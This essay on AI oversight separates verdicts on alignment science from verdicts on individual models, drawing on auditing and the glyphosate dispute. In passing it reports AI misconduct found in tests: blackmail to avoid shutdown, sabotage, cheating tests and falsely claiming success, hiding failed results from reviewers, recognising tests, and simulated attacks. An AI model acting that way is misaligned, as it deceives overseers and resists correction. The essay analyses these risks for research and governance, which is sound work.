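The speed of alignment research matters because AI also accelerates research on making AI more capable. If alignment research still depends on a few slow humans when that happens, Carlsmith expects disaster unless alignment turns out to be easy or developers hold back.

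Carlsmith proposes to automate experimental research first, because people are good at judging it. When an automated research assistant proposes an experiment on a language model, humans can run it and look at the result, as they do in biology or physics. They are much worse at judging work they can assess only by thinking and arguing about it, such as a new theory of how agents form goals. He would then use a great deal of automated experimental work to find better ways of checking the other kind.

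An alignment MVP isn't a full hand-over, because humans may keep checking its work. In *Types of Handoff to AIs* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo separates handing over trust from handing over decisions, and notes that either can happen without the other. A company that lets an AI system choose its experiments, inside a secure environment that the system can't damage, has handed over some decisions but not much trust. If the system could ruin the company but asks permission for everything, the company has handed over a lot of trust but few decisions.

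Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* goes further than Carlsmith and describes what a nearly complete handover would take. The AI systems would do virtually all the work of developing and aligning their successors, deal with outside dangers such as rival AI projects, and make the strategic decisions. They would still answer to some group of humans on long-run questions, such as how people should govern the Earth.

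Corrigibility alone wouldn't be enough for this job, because an obedient but foolish system could approve a dangerous successor despite good intentions. Redwood Research therefore looks for a "Basin of Good Deference", in which each generation makes the next one wiser and more competent as well as better aligned. The post recommends handing over to systems only slightly above the minimum ability required, since weaker systems are easier to oversee and less likely to be scheming (covertly pursuing aims of their own). People could also hand over some tasks before others, for example keeping strategy for a while if the systems were good at research but poor at strategy.

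The post's guess is that, after a good start, the systems would have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks with perhaps a month's lead over their rivals. This mostly assumes that somebody has already ruled out scheming, which is a big assumption. The post also says that nobody knows how easy it is to get into the basin, or knows for certain that the basin exists.

### Whether trust passes to the successors

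The safety case for Heron 2.1, the invented coding assistant, did not cover work on Heron's own training or monitoring, which would make up most of a hand-over. Heron might be perfectly reliable at writing code and still be bad at judging whether Heron 3 is safe.

Small risks also compound over a chain of successors. If each aligned system has a 95% chance of producing an aligned successor, the chance that alignment lasts ten generations is about 60%. If the basin is real, the risk of failure should shrink as the systems get better at aligning their successors. If that risk starts at 5% and halves each generation, the chance of lasting ten generations is about 90%. But if each successor is harder to align than the last, the risk could grow. If it starts at only 1% and doubles each generation, the chance of lasting seven generations is about 18%. An examiner who knew everything about the first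 system would still not know which of these chains it would start.

In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute describe a chain in which Agent 0 supplies evidence that Agent 1 isn't scheming, Agent 1 does the same for Agent 2, and so on. At each step, the research produces an overall estimate of how likely the next agent is to be safe. They argue that this estimate could be disastrously wrong even if no agent sabotages the work.

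Much alignment research requires judgements that people make badly and can't easily check, such as how far the results of an experiment on a small model apply to a large one. If developers train an agent on human approval of such judgements, the agent will learn to make the mistakes that humans approve. It may also make mistakes that no human would think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that writes a test for scheming and saves it under the file name "scheming_test.py", from which the model under test can learn that it is being tested for scheming.

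The agents' results may also share hidden weaknesses, since the agents share weights and training data. Suppose ten studies indicate that the next agent is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about 1 in 10 million. But if all ten depend on the same theory of how models behave, and that theory has a 5% chance of being false, that chance could be 5% or more. Even if every study is competent, anyone who assumes the errors are independent would be far too confident in the combined result. The 50 systems pose the same problem, except that here the shared fault is in the evidence.

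In most sciences, later work exposes such errors. Physicists gave up the aether, the medium they once thought carried light, after experiments produced evidence against it. With alignment, the release of a misaligned system may be what exposes the error. The quality of present systems' work also gives some reason for concern. On coding tasks that were impossible to complete, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples, according to company documents from spring 2026 that Bowkis and colleagues cite. People currently catch many such errors fairly easily, but they are less likely to catch them on harder tasks.

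Supporters of hand-over have some good answers. The steps can be small, so that each agent has to judge a successor only slightly more capable than itself. Humans also don't need to check superhuman work at the start, because an alignment MVP works at about the level of the best human experts. And a trustworthy agent that wasn't sure about its successor could refuse to approve it, which no test suite can do on its own initiative. But refusal helps only if the agent notices the problem, and Bowkis and colleagues worry about errors that both the agent and its reviewers miss.

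Carlsmith suggests studying how trust extends from easy tasks to hard ones. If people can judge physics problems of difficulty 1 and 2 but not 3, they can train a system on level 1 and test it on level 2. Its performance there is evidence about how it will do on level 3. Bowkis and colleagues accept that this might work, but only if researchers can predict how training will carry over. They also discuss breaking a hard judgement into easier ones that humans can check. Existing schemes for this have no good way to recombine the easier judgements when their uncertainties are related, and experts may still disagree about some of those judgements.

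The two sides are closer than this suggests, since both want much the same experiment. Carlsmith proposes keeping recent results in string theory out of a system's training data, then seeing whether physicists from other specialities can use the system to reproduce them. Bowkis and colleagues propose giving non-experts research problems that somebody solved after the system's training data ended. If the non-experts usually reached the right answers, the case for hand-over would be much stronger. If they were often confidently wrong, it would be hard to justify letting agents certify their successors.

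Even a good result would not cover work beyond human ability, because there are no known answers to check such work against. Geoffrey Irving, one of the paper's co-authors, made a similar point in a June 2026 interview for the 80,000 Hours Podcast. According to Tom Reed's summary, Irving thinks AI companies' alignment plans might work, but sees no compelling evidence that they will keep working beyond human level.

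*three thoughts on civilisational handoff* argues that AI systems might later return decisions to humans, and that humans should therefore keep their decision-making institutions in working order. This is sensible and would take fairly little effort. It would help much more if the systems were trustworthy but unsuited to some decisions than if they were untrustworthy, because untrustworthy systems would have little reason to give decisions back.

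A verdict on whether a particular AI system is aligned could stand in for a verdict on the state of alignment science only if it covered the system's judgement about its successors as well as its own aims. To give such a verdict, an examiner would need to know how alignment carries over from one task to another and from one generation of systems to the next, which only research can establish.

### Evidence on how alignment training carries over

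*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) reports some of this research. In earlier tests, AI models from several companies had sometimes misbehaved, for example by blackmailing a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. Researchers at Anthropic gave Claude Sonnet 4 various kinds of extra training, then measured how often it misbehaved in three fictional situations that tempted it to commit blackmail, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

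| Extra training | Amount (tokens) | Misconduct in the three tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Examples of an AI system declining similar temptations | About 30 million | 15% |
| Similar examples in which it also reasons about its values | About 30 million | About 3% |
| More of those | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Examples of an AI system advising users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

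The last row is surprising because in those examples a person has the dilemma and the AI system only gives advice, whereas in the tests the AI system has the dilemma and can act. The training carried over anyway, with about a twenty-eighth as much data. The model that received it also did best overall on a broader assessment of misbehaviour. The quality of the answers made a large difference, since misconduct went back up to 19% when the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution for it.

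Training on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems behaving well cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% in one experiment, although the stories weren't specifically about blackmail. In a separate experiment with a smaller model, the improvement from the constitution documents lasted through later training by trial and error.

Training directly on situations like the tests reduced the measured misconduct but did not reduce misbehaviour on separate audits. In the earlier formula, it barely raised *r* and lowered *d*. Suppose a method aligns 90% of systems, and an inspection catches 90% of the rest and wrongly fails 10% of aligned systems. The developer then trains its systems on the inspection's questions, and the inspection now catches only 10% of the misaligned ones. The pass rate rises from 82% to 90%, but the probability that a system which passed is aligned falls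 from 0.99 to 0.90. An examiner should therefore ask whether a developer has trained on anything resembling the test.

Something like this happened with real products. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had such training and almost never committed blackmail in the test. But Kutasov and colleagues found that in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had the newer kinds of training instead.

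Kutasov and colleagues don't believe that the newer methods would make a model less likely to learn to cheat if other parts of its training rewarded cheating. The trained models also gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think, and the gap persisted even in Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers take this as a sign that the models had not fully adopted Claude's character.

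The Mythos 5 case suggests that the benefits of Anthropic's newer methods don't carry over to every situation. By May 2026 Anthropic had used these methods on every production model since Opus 4.5, presumably including Mythos 5, which still attacked a real software maintainer during a hacking exercise.

The experiments also mostly tested whether alignment carries over between situations, but a hand-over requires it to carry over between generations of models. Kutasov and colleagues worked mainly with Anthropic's small and medium-sized models. They saw improvements when the company applied the methods to larger ones, but have no systematic evidence about how the methods scale. They acknowledge that their audits can't rule out situations in which Claude would take catastrophic action on its own, and write that "aligning super intelligent AI models is still an unsolved problem".

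Developers could collect better evidence of whether a method will keep working on new models with fairly little extra work. Before training each model, a company could write down how much it expects the method to reduce misconduct on tests it has never trained on, then publish that prediction next to the result. Accurate predictions across several generations would be some reason to trust the method on the next model, though a weaker one if that model were the first that could recognise every test.

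## Why the two verdicts are confused

If a company published such a prediction next to the result, readers would see evidence about the company's method and evidence about one model on the same page. They could easily confuse the two, and the field's vocabulary makes that more likely.

"Alignment" names both a research field and a property of a system. In the title *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, from researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, alignment is work that people or AI agents do. In Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, it is a property that Mythos 5 had too little of. A headline about "a big advance in alignment" could therefore mean that researchers have learned something or that a new model behaves better. Medicine avoids this confusion by using separate terms for the field (oncology) and the patient's condition (cancer-free).

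The field also gets most of its evidence about advanced systems from a few companies' products. American and Chinese companies develop almost all the leading general-purpose models, according to UN News' *‘The science is here’*. The UK AI Security Institute's study of models that recognise tests covered eight models from two companies, and Anthropic's work on how alignment training generalises used its own models. A finding stated about "language models" in general may therefore rest on evidence from Claude alone.

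Panels cite what companies report about single models. For example, the UN scientific panel's September brief on losing control of AI relied partly on companies' own accounts of one break-in. Readers who see such an account in a UN document may assume the panel checked it.

Some experts also work on both kinds of verdict. Stephen Casper is the first-named author of *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, which covers what examiners of a system need to see, and of the 2026 Singapore Consensus, which covers what the field should study next. A panel assessing the field benefits from members who understand inspections. But a journalist who interviews such an expert may hear opinions on both the science and one company's model.

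The word "independent" also causes confusion. UN News calls the UN panel "fully independent", and METR and Redwood Research used the same word for their investigation at OpenAI. The panel's members assessed existing evidence, while the investigators read the transcripts of OpenAI's agents. "Independent" describes who the examiners answer to, not what they examined. Amandeep Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, went further and described realities in the panel's report as "independently verified". He was talking about how unevenly the benefits of AI are spread, so the phrase didn't distort anyone's view of a particular system, but it wrongly implies that the panel, which reviewed the literature, had verified those realities itself.

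Seth and Sankarapu ask for more than independence from the company. They call a safety claim "fragile" if an independent party can't reproduce the check under comparable conditions, or if the evidence is the wrong kind to support the claim. A fragile claim may be true, but a company's fragile claim stays fragile even after 40 independent experts have read the company's report about it.

### The audit expectation gap

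Financial auditors have argued about a similar confusion since 1974, when Carl Liggio, a lawyer for the accounting firm Arthur Young, described an "expectation gap" between auditors and the people who use company accounts. Here, the term means the difference between what an auditor verified and what readers believe the auditor verified. An auditor gives an opinion on whether a company's accounts present a true and fair view, without mistakes large enough to matter. A company can receive a clean opinion and still be badly run or about to lose its biggest customer.

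ACCA, a professional body for accountants, surveyed 11,000 members of the public in 11 countries for *Closing the expectation gap in audit* (2019). Only 34% picked the correct description of an auditor's role from four options. Random guessing would have scored 25%, which was the UK result. The test was a little harsh, because one wrong answer differed from the right one mainly in having the auditor "verify" the accounts rather than give an opinion on them, a distinction that matters a great deal to auditors but probably to few other people.

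A less excusable result is that 55% of respondents agreed there would be no company failures if auditors did their job properly. In Malaysia, 75% agreed. And 35% expected auditors always to detect and report any fraud, however small, although auditing standards require only reasonable assurance that the accounts contain no material misstatement.

People who knew what auditors do expected less of them. Among those who picked the correct description of an auditor's job, 46% accepted that auditors will sometimes miss even a major fraud, compared with 18% of those who thought an auditor verifies the accuracy of the accounts. This is only a correlation, and people who follow business news may differ in other ways.

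The academic evidence broadly agrees. Quick's *The audit expectation gap* reviews 88 studies and finds that the most common gap concerns fraud. People also typically misunderstand a clean opinion to mean that the company is financially sound. Specialists don't always share the public's mistakes. A 1988 American study found no wide gap between auditors and bank lending officers over the auditor's role when a company's survival is in doubt. But a 1991 study found significant differences between auditors and judges, so education alone doesn't seem to be enough. Quick warns that some of the studies are lower in quality.

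One remedy is a longer audit report that explains what the auditor did, which changed readers' perceptions in a 1991 British study of business students. But it can't help people who never open the report, and ACCA cites the UK competition authority's observation that most people will never read an auditor's opinion. A customer who sees a certification logo on an AI product is similarly unlikely to read any report behind it.

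The gap can also be an excuse. Some scholars in Quick's review think the profession has acted out of self-interest, and ACCA concedes that some accountants may have blamed public ignorance to resist change. ACCA therefore separates the "knowledge gap", between what people think auditors do and what auditors actually do, from a "performance gap", where auditors fall short of their own standards. Both can exist at once. After the PIP breast implant fraud, TÜV Rheinland was right that many people misunderstood its job, but a court still found it negligent.

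AI verdicts invite misunderstandings of the same kind. The examples here are invented.

| What the examiner found | What a reader may believe |
|---|---|
| The company reviews the risk of hidden aims every six months. | The company's models have no hidden aims. |
| This version did not deceive anyone in 10,000 tests. | The model is honest. |
| The method worked on 20 small models. | The company's new flagship is aligned. |
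| No reliable method exists for much more capable systems. | Every AI product on sale is dangerous. |

The "audit gap" that Seth and Sankarapu measure concerns examiners' access, not readers' beliefs. Better access would narrow the audit gap but might widen the expectation gap, because people would expect more from an auditor who had seen the model's weights. ACCA suspects something similar happened in finance, with the public expecting more as auditors took on more work.

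### Two verdicts on glyphosate

Glyphosate, the active ingredient in Roundup, is the world's most widely used weedkiller. In March 2015 the World Health Organization's International Agency for Research on Cancer classed it as "probably carcinogenic to humans". That November the European Food Safety Authority found it "unlikely to pose a carcinogenic hazard to humans".

| | IARC | EFSA |
|---|---|---|
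| **Question** | Can glyphosate, or a product containing it, cause cancer in at least some circumstances? | Is glyphosate itself safe enough to stay on the EU's approved list, if people use it as directed? |
| **Evidence** | Published research and public government reports | Published research and unpublished industry studies |
| **What outsiders could check** | All the evidence IARC used | Summaries of the unpublished studies |
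| **Finding** | Probably carcinogenic | Cancer hazard unlikely, but people need a new limit on how much they swallow in a day |

People often explain the disagreement by distinguishing a hazard from a risk. A shark is a hazard, but it poses little risk to someone who stays on the beach. IARC identifies hazards, even when the risk at current exposure levels is very low. *Debate rages over herbicide's cancer risk* (Nature News, 2015) explains that EFSA is mainly concerned with whether approved uses are safe. If this distinction fully explained the disagreement, both agencies could be right.

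It explains only part of the disagreement, because EFSA's conclusion was also about the hazard. The agencies disagreed about whether the substance can cause cancer at all, partly because they counted different things as the substance. IARC considered commercial weedkillers as well as pure glyphosate. Some studies found that the weedkillers damaged DNA, and EFSA thought other ingredients had probably caused some of the damage.

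IARC and the European reviewers also had different evidence. IARC (2017) explains that its working groups review only research that has been openly published or accepted by a journal, along with public reports from government agencies. IARC therefore knew of some industry studies only through regulators' summaries. The European reviewers had the original reports and relied on five more animal studies. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which also considers glyphosate unlikely to cause cancer, has called its own review "more robust" because it used 15 animal studies while IARC used eight. Bayer, which sells glyphosate, quotes this on its website, but the count is the EPA's.

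The extra studies can't explain the whole disagreement, since both agencies looked at the same research on people. Some studies found that patients with non-Hodgkin lymphoma, a cancer of the immune system, were more likely to have used glyphosate than people without the disease. A large study that followed pesticide users over time found no clear link. IARC called the human evidence "limited", meaning that a causal link was credible but that chance or bias could also explain the results. According to EFSA's *Glyphosate*, all but one of the experts from EU member states agreed that neither the human nor the animal evidence demonstrated causality. On the human evidence, these two positions are closer than the headlines suggest, because a link can be credible before anyone has demonstrated it.

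The animal studies left even more room for judgement. Christopher Portier, a scientist who had advised IARC's working group, re-analysed data from the industry studies and sent the EU an open letter about tumours that it seemed to have overlooked. de Seze and de Bruijn (2017) replied for EFSA and the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA). One of the disputed studies had four groups of 51 male mice, given from no glyphosate up to a high dose:

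| Lung tumours | No glyphosate | Low dose | Middle dose | High dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malignant | 5 | 5 | 7 | 11 |
| Benign | 9 | 7 | 9 | 4 |
| Total | 14 | 12 | 16 | 15 |

The malignant tumours increase with the dose, but the total hardly changes. Because benign tumours of this type can become malignant, de Seze and de Bruijn considered the total more reliable and saw no effect. Their argument is sensible but perhaps not conclusive, because the total would also stay flat if glyphosate made benign tumours turn malignant sooner.

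They also objected that anyone who runs many statistical tests will find something. With 20 independent tests at the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. They accepted that re-analysing raw data is valid if the analyst fixes the plan before seeing the results. They acknowledged that the EU's reports had not specifically documented seven of Portier's eight findings, because the assessors had considered them irrelevant.

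Those omissions show why access to the unpublished studies mattered to outsiders. In 2016 four members of the European Parliament asked EFSA for them and received only part. The EU's General Court annulled EFSA's refusals in March 2019, according to a notice on the European Ombudsman's website. EFSA had more evidence than IARC, but readers could check IARC's reasoning more easily. One toxicologist told Nature News that he had traced a statement in EFSA's report to a teleconference and found no further explanation. EFSA's head of pesticides replied that the process was "very transparent".

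### The dispute in public

Opinions about which agency had the better procedure seem to have depended heavily on the result. Environmental groups welcomed IARC's finding in March, while Monsanto said it was "outraged". In November, industry groups welcomed EFSA's finding and Greenpeace called it a "whitewash".

According to the law firm Dechert, IARC's classification triggered US lawsuits from people who blamed Roundup for their cancer, although the EPA had repeatedly reached the opposite conclusion. The Supreme Court ruled 7–2 for Monsanto in June 2026. As Hjelmaas explains in *SCOTUS Rules FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims for Roundup Cancer Warnings*, the court held that people can't sue under state law over a missing cancer warning when the EPA has approved the label without one. The ruling was about who controls the label, so it isn't evidence about whether Roundup causes cancer.

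Scientists still disagree about whether glyphosate causes cancer. A 2025 study by the Ramazzini Institute found several types of cancer in rats given doses that the EU considers safe. ECHA's experts reviewed the study and in September 2026 reaffirmed their view that glyphosate is not carcinogenic, as Henderson reports in *EU Reaffirms Stance That Glyphosate is Not Carcinogenic After Considering New Data*. In November, researchers at the US National Institutes of Health released three analyses linking glyphosate to cancer, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Three New NIH Studies Link Glyphosate to Cancer* (2026). Health Nerd's blog post *Glyphosate Still Probably Doesn't Cause Cancer* (2026) objects that these analyses contain no new data and don't show much of a link.

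News summaries still tend to present the findings side by side as if they answered the same question. Henderson contrasts the EU's position with that of the WHO, which "declared the herbicide a 'probable carcinogen' in 2015". IARC is part of the WHO, but in 2016 a joint meeting of the WHO and the UN food agency found that glyphosate was unlikely to pose a cancer risk to people through their diet, so the WHO's name is attached to both answers. The summary of PBS News' *Does this weed killer cause cancer?* (2026) pairs researchers who concluded that glyphosate "likely causes cancer in humans" with others who consider it safe "when used as instructed". The first claim is about what the substance can do, while the second depends partly on how people use it.

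### Where the comparison with AI fails

IARC and EFSA were judging the same substance. A panel that reviews alignment science and an agency that inspects a model would be judging different things, so they could disagree in public without either being wrong. That should make the AI case easier to sort out, if people notice the difference.

EFSA also reviewed studies rather than inspecting the contents of weedkiller containers, and most of the unpublished studies came from industry. An examiner with access to a model can run new tests, which is closer to checking the product itself.

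In other ways, AI is harder to assess than glyphosate. Glyphosate has the same chemical structure in every field, whereas developers change their models every few months, and some models can detect that they are being tested. Toxicologists reached opposite conclusions about glyphosate even with decades of animal studies and agreed international guidance on how to run them. Alignment researchers have a much shorter record of studies and much less agreed guidance.

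In the glyphosate case, the agency with private evidence was the more reassuring one, but this needn't hold for AI. A company's private files may contain undisclosed incidents and failed experiments, and an inspector who read them could easily be more worried than a panel that saw only the published successes.

### From research to product

One mistake is to treat progress in research as clearance for a product. In July 2026 António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, welcomed the UN panel's report by saying "The science is here", and UN News put the quote in its headline. Someone who read only the headline might think that scientists now know how to make AI safe. Guterres meant that governments had enough evidence and should act now. The report finds that reliable methods of controlling highly autonomous systems are lacking.

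Readers could draw the same inference from the glyphosate coverage. EFSA had assessed the ingredient, and its announcement left EU member states to re-assess the products containing it. Reuters' headline, *European scientific advisers say glyphosate unlikely to cause cancer* (2015), was accurate, and the article identified glyphosate as the active ingredient in Roundup. A gardener could reasonably have concluded that Roundup was also unlikely to cause cancer.

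Campaigners made the inference in the other direction. PAN Europe, a network that opposes pesticides, called glyphosate "this dangerous pesticide" in *EFSA’s (un-)scientific opinion* and cited IARC's classification in the same sentence. IARC had not estimated how dangerous glyphosate is in normal use. Yoshua Bengio's comment at the launch of the UN report could be misread in the same way. He said that science "currently cannot guarantee" that increasingly capable AI won't cause catastrophic harm, which is a judgement on the science and doesn't show that a particular chatbot is unsafe.

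Suppose a panel correctly finds that a method aligns 99% of systems when developers apply all of it. But one developer in five skips a stage, and the shortened method aligns only half of those developers' systems. If each developer builds one system, the share that is aligned is 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.5, or about 89%. A buyer relying on the panel's figure would expect a randomly chosen system to have a 1% chance of being misaligned, when the true chance is about 11%.

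### From one model to the science

The opposite mistake is to treat one well-behaved model as proof that researchers have solved the problem. Monsanto made the same kind of mistake in its response to IARC. *Monsanto escalates attack on decision classifying glyphosate as ‘probably carcinogen’*, from the advocacy site Genetic Literacy Project, quotes the company's Robb Fraley as saying that respected agencies had determined that "all labeled uses of glyphosate are safe". Regulators had approved those uses, but their approval doesn't settle whether glyphosate can cause cancer in other circumstances, which was IARC's question.

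In AI, a reasonable remark about why models behave well can lead people to a mistaken conclusion about a training method. For example, Anthropic suggested that improved alignment training may have contributed to its newer models' better conduct in simulated hacking challenges. Somebody who drops the "may" and reports that the training works is claiming more than Anthropic did.

Even if examiners could know that a model was aligned, it would be weak evidence about the method that produced it. By the formula for a clean record, one success puts an upper limit of 95% on the method's failure rate, because a method that fails 19 times out of 20 will still produce an aligned system on the first try 5% of the time. Companies are also more likely to announce a model that turned out well, which weakens the evidence further.

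Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* avoids confusing the two verdicts. It reports a large drop in misconduct but still calls the alignment of superintelligent models unsolved. A news story that quoted only the drop would have been accurate but misleading.

### Questions that identify a verdict

A reader can usually tell which verdict a statement gives by asking five questions:

- **About what?** The answer might be a method, one version of a model in one job, or a company.
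- **As of when?** The date that matters is when the examiners stopped collecting evidence, which may be months before they published.
- **On what access?** "Independent experts" may have read papers, questioned the model or searched its training records.
- **Against what standard?** A finding of "low risk" is hard to use without a definition of "low".
- **Valid until when?** A verdict may lapse on a date, or when a developer retrains the model or gives it new tools.

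The table applies them to EFSA's finding and to two findings about AI from 2026.

| | EFSA on glyphosate | UN panel's report | METR on four developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **About what?** | One ingredient, in its approved uses | Methods of controlling highly autonomous AI systems | AI agents working inside the companies |
| **As of when?** | November 2015 | July 2026 | 16 February to 16 March 2026 |
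| **On what access?** | Published research and unpublished industry studies | Existing research and reports | Internal models, their raw reasoning and confidential information |
| **Against what standard?** | EU criteria for classing a substance as carcinogenic | Whether reliable methods exist | Whether the agents could start a rogue deployment and make it very hard to shut down |
| **Valid until when?** | July 2023, when EFSA published a new assessment | The next annual report, in time for a UN meeting in May 2027 | The next exercise, which METR tentatively planned for late 2026 |

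The last row gives the dates when someone planned to reassess or did so. METR's finding may have stopped applying well before the date listed for it, because a developer that gave its agents a more capable model in April would already have changed what METR had assessed.

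## Whether one institution should give both verdicts

The UN panel judged the science and METR judged four companies, but some bodies, such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), do both kinds of work. AISI sent a letter to the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, on 29 November 2026 (AI Security Institute, 2026). *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) quotes AISI's leaders as writing that "no known methods" can make a model reliably do what its developers want, which is a verdict on the field. AISI also evaluated a particular model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and found that it hid failed results from reviewers and, in 85% of runs, suspected that someone was examining it.

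An outsider can compare the finding about methods with published research, but would need access to the model or the transcripts to check the finding about GPT-6.2 Astra.

### The case for two institutions

A review can persuade people who distrust its authors only if they can check its evidence. The IPCC, for example, admits unpublished material only when reviewers can get a copy. An inspector, however, has to handle trade secrets and unrepaired security holes, and a company will show less if it expects them to appear in a published review. If one body did both jobs and reported in its review that a training method often fails on recent models, readers couldn't tell whether the claim rested on 40 published papers or one confidential file. AISI already publishes research while working with Britain's national security agencies, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers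 lurking in AI* (2026).

The two jobs also need different kinds of authority. A review needs scientists from many countries to read papers, which requires no legal powers. An inspection works best with a legal right to enter a company and demand its records, which only governments can grant. Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI for 134 developing countries, describes governments' wariness of mixing the two in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. When governments set up the UN panel, developing countries wanted to give it some guidance and have more say in choosing its experts, but richer countries fiercely opposed any channel for government influence. Giving the panel inspection powers would probably reopen that argument, because few governments would grant such powers to experts they couldn't direct.

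There was much wider agreement that the panel should be independent of big technology companies, yet four of its 40 members have their main jobs at American ones. That is tolerable when the panel reviews published papers, since anyone can read them. If the panel inspected models, those four members might read a competitor's training records.

An inspector that also judged the science would be assessing its own tests. Rishi Sunak, who created AISI as prime minister, told The Star that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework", and the same applies to inspectors. Suppose an agency has certified 30 systems using one test for hidden aims. If it then reviewed the science and found that the test usually misses such aims, it should withdraw all 30 certificates, which gives it a reason to judge the test favourably. The bias could also run the other way, because finding the science weak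 would support the case for more inspection.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) also has an interest in the verdicts because it develops safety measures as well as testing them. In February 2026 it announced the first 60 projects under its Alignment Project, a research fund that had reached £27 million with help from partners. If AISI assessed a method developed in one of these projects, it would be judging work it had helped fund.

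Nothing in AISI's recent work suggests that it judges itself leniently. It disclosed the mistake in its instructions during the July hacking exercise, and it was slower than Anthropic to credit newer models with better aims. This reflects well on the current staff, but a government designing an institution has to allow for the possibility that later staff may be worse.

### The case for one institution

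Few people can examine a frontier model. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff just before its new powers were due to begin. People who know how to search a model for hidden aims are also well placed to judge research on such searches, so two institutions would have to compete to hire the same people.

Having one institution give both verdicts saves less than it seems to, because staff can't work on a review and an evaluation at the same time. If an evaluation takes six people two months, a staff of 36 can complete 36 evaluations a year. If a third of them spend the year writing a review, the number falls to 24. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, call AISI's technical staff its most critical asset and warn against overstretching them.

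Another argument for having one institution give both verdicts is that inspectors see failures that are never published. In the earlier example, a method failed for five of 20 developers, and none of the five reported it. A panel reading the published successes would have underestimated the failure rate, but an inspector with access to all 20 developers would have known it.

A review without access also lags behind current research. In *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) point out that an emphasis on peer-reviewed research excludes the most current information, which companies hold privately. The first round of the International AI Safety Report accepted some work that no journal had reviewed, but it had no way to use proprietary or classified data.

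These are strong reasons to give reviewers the inspectors' findings, but weaker reasons to put both groups under one director. Reviewers could use the findings without employing the inspectors if someone had the right to share them.

### The EU's scientific panel and AI Office

The EU's AI Act connects a panel of scientists to an inspector. Article 68 provides for a scientific panel of experts who are independent of AI developers and keep confidential what they learn. They advise the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, and help it develop evaluation methods. If the panel becomes worried about a model, the process can go like this:

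1. The panel sends the AI Office a "qualified alert", explaining why it suspects that the model poses a concrete risk at EU level (Article 90).
2. The Commission demands documents and other information from the developer (Article 91). The panel can also ask the Commission to make such a demand when it needs the information for its own work.
3. The AI Office evaluates the model, either because the documents weren't enough or to investigate a systemic risk (Article 92). It can ask for access to the model, including its source code, and can appoint outside experts to do the work. Those experts may be members of the panel.

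Stan reports that Brussels could demand access to frontier models from 2 August 2026. The arrangement is still very new, and the AI Act's scientific panel first met in person on 23 November, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. That month the Commission also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, as Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

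The panel's scientists can issue an alert but can't decide what happens next, because the Act allows the Commission to act on an alert but doesn't require it to. Separating the experts' suspicion from the legal decision is sensible, though an official under political pressure could leave an alert unanswered. The panel also needs evidence to justify an alert, and some of the best evidence requires the access to the model that the alert is supposed to provide. The panel's right to request information helps only if the Commission agrees to forward the request.

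A bigger weakness is that one expert could help design a test, sign the alert about a model and then run the test on that model. A rule against holding more than one of these roles in the same case would easily fix this. The AI Office has at least considered part of the problem. It held a workshop on how qualified and independent outside evaluators should be and published a report on it, the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

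The EU panel also isn't a substitute for the UN's. Its main job is to help an enforcer, which doesn't require it to tell the public whether anyone knows how to align AI.

### The two roles of the UK AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute (AISI) often inspects models before their release. In September 2026 it published *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, based on tests from before the model went on sale. A developer or regulator can use such a finding about one named model when deciding whether the release should go ahead.

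AISI has also supported the main review of the field, the International AI Safety Report, by providing its secretariat, as the AI Security Institute explained in 2024. Pouget and colleagues describe AISI's knowledge as a significant benefit to the report and doubt that the UN could easily match it. Britain therefore used one institute to staff both the review and the testing of systems, but the review's chair, Yoshua Bengio, had editorial control, and the report used only published sources. This separation is probably the best feature of the British arrangement, although it also meant that the review couldn't use most of what AISI had learned from testing.

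AISI published some of that knowledge in December 2025 in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on two years of its own tests. The report covers more than 30 models and presents aggregated results, according to the trade association techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). Aggregating results lets an inspector tell the public about general trends without exposing each company's secrets, but it also makes those trends hard for outsiders to check.

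All of this depends on companies' goodwill, because AISI can't compel anyone to share a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri recount that in September 2026 the White House asked the leading developers to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. AISI got its access back after 17 days. A review of published research could have continued during such a dispute, which is a practical reason not to make the review depend on the inspector.

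British reformers disagree about what AISI should become. ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, wants to make it an independent regulator that can enforce safety standards. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* recommends making it an independent technical body that advances the science of evaluation and supports outside assessors but does not regulate.

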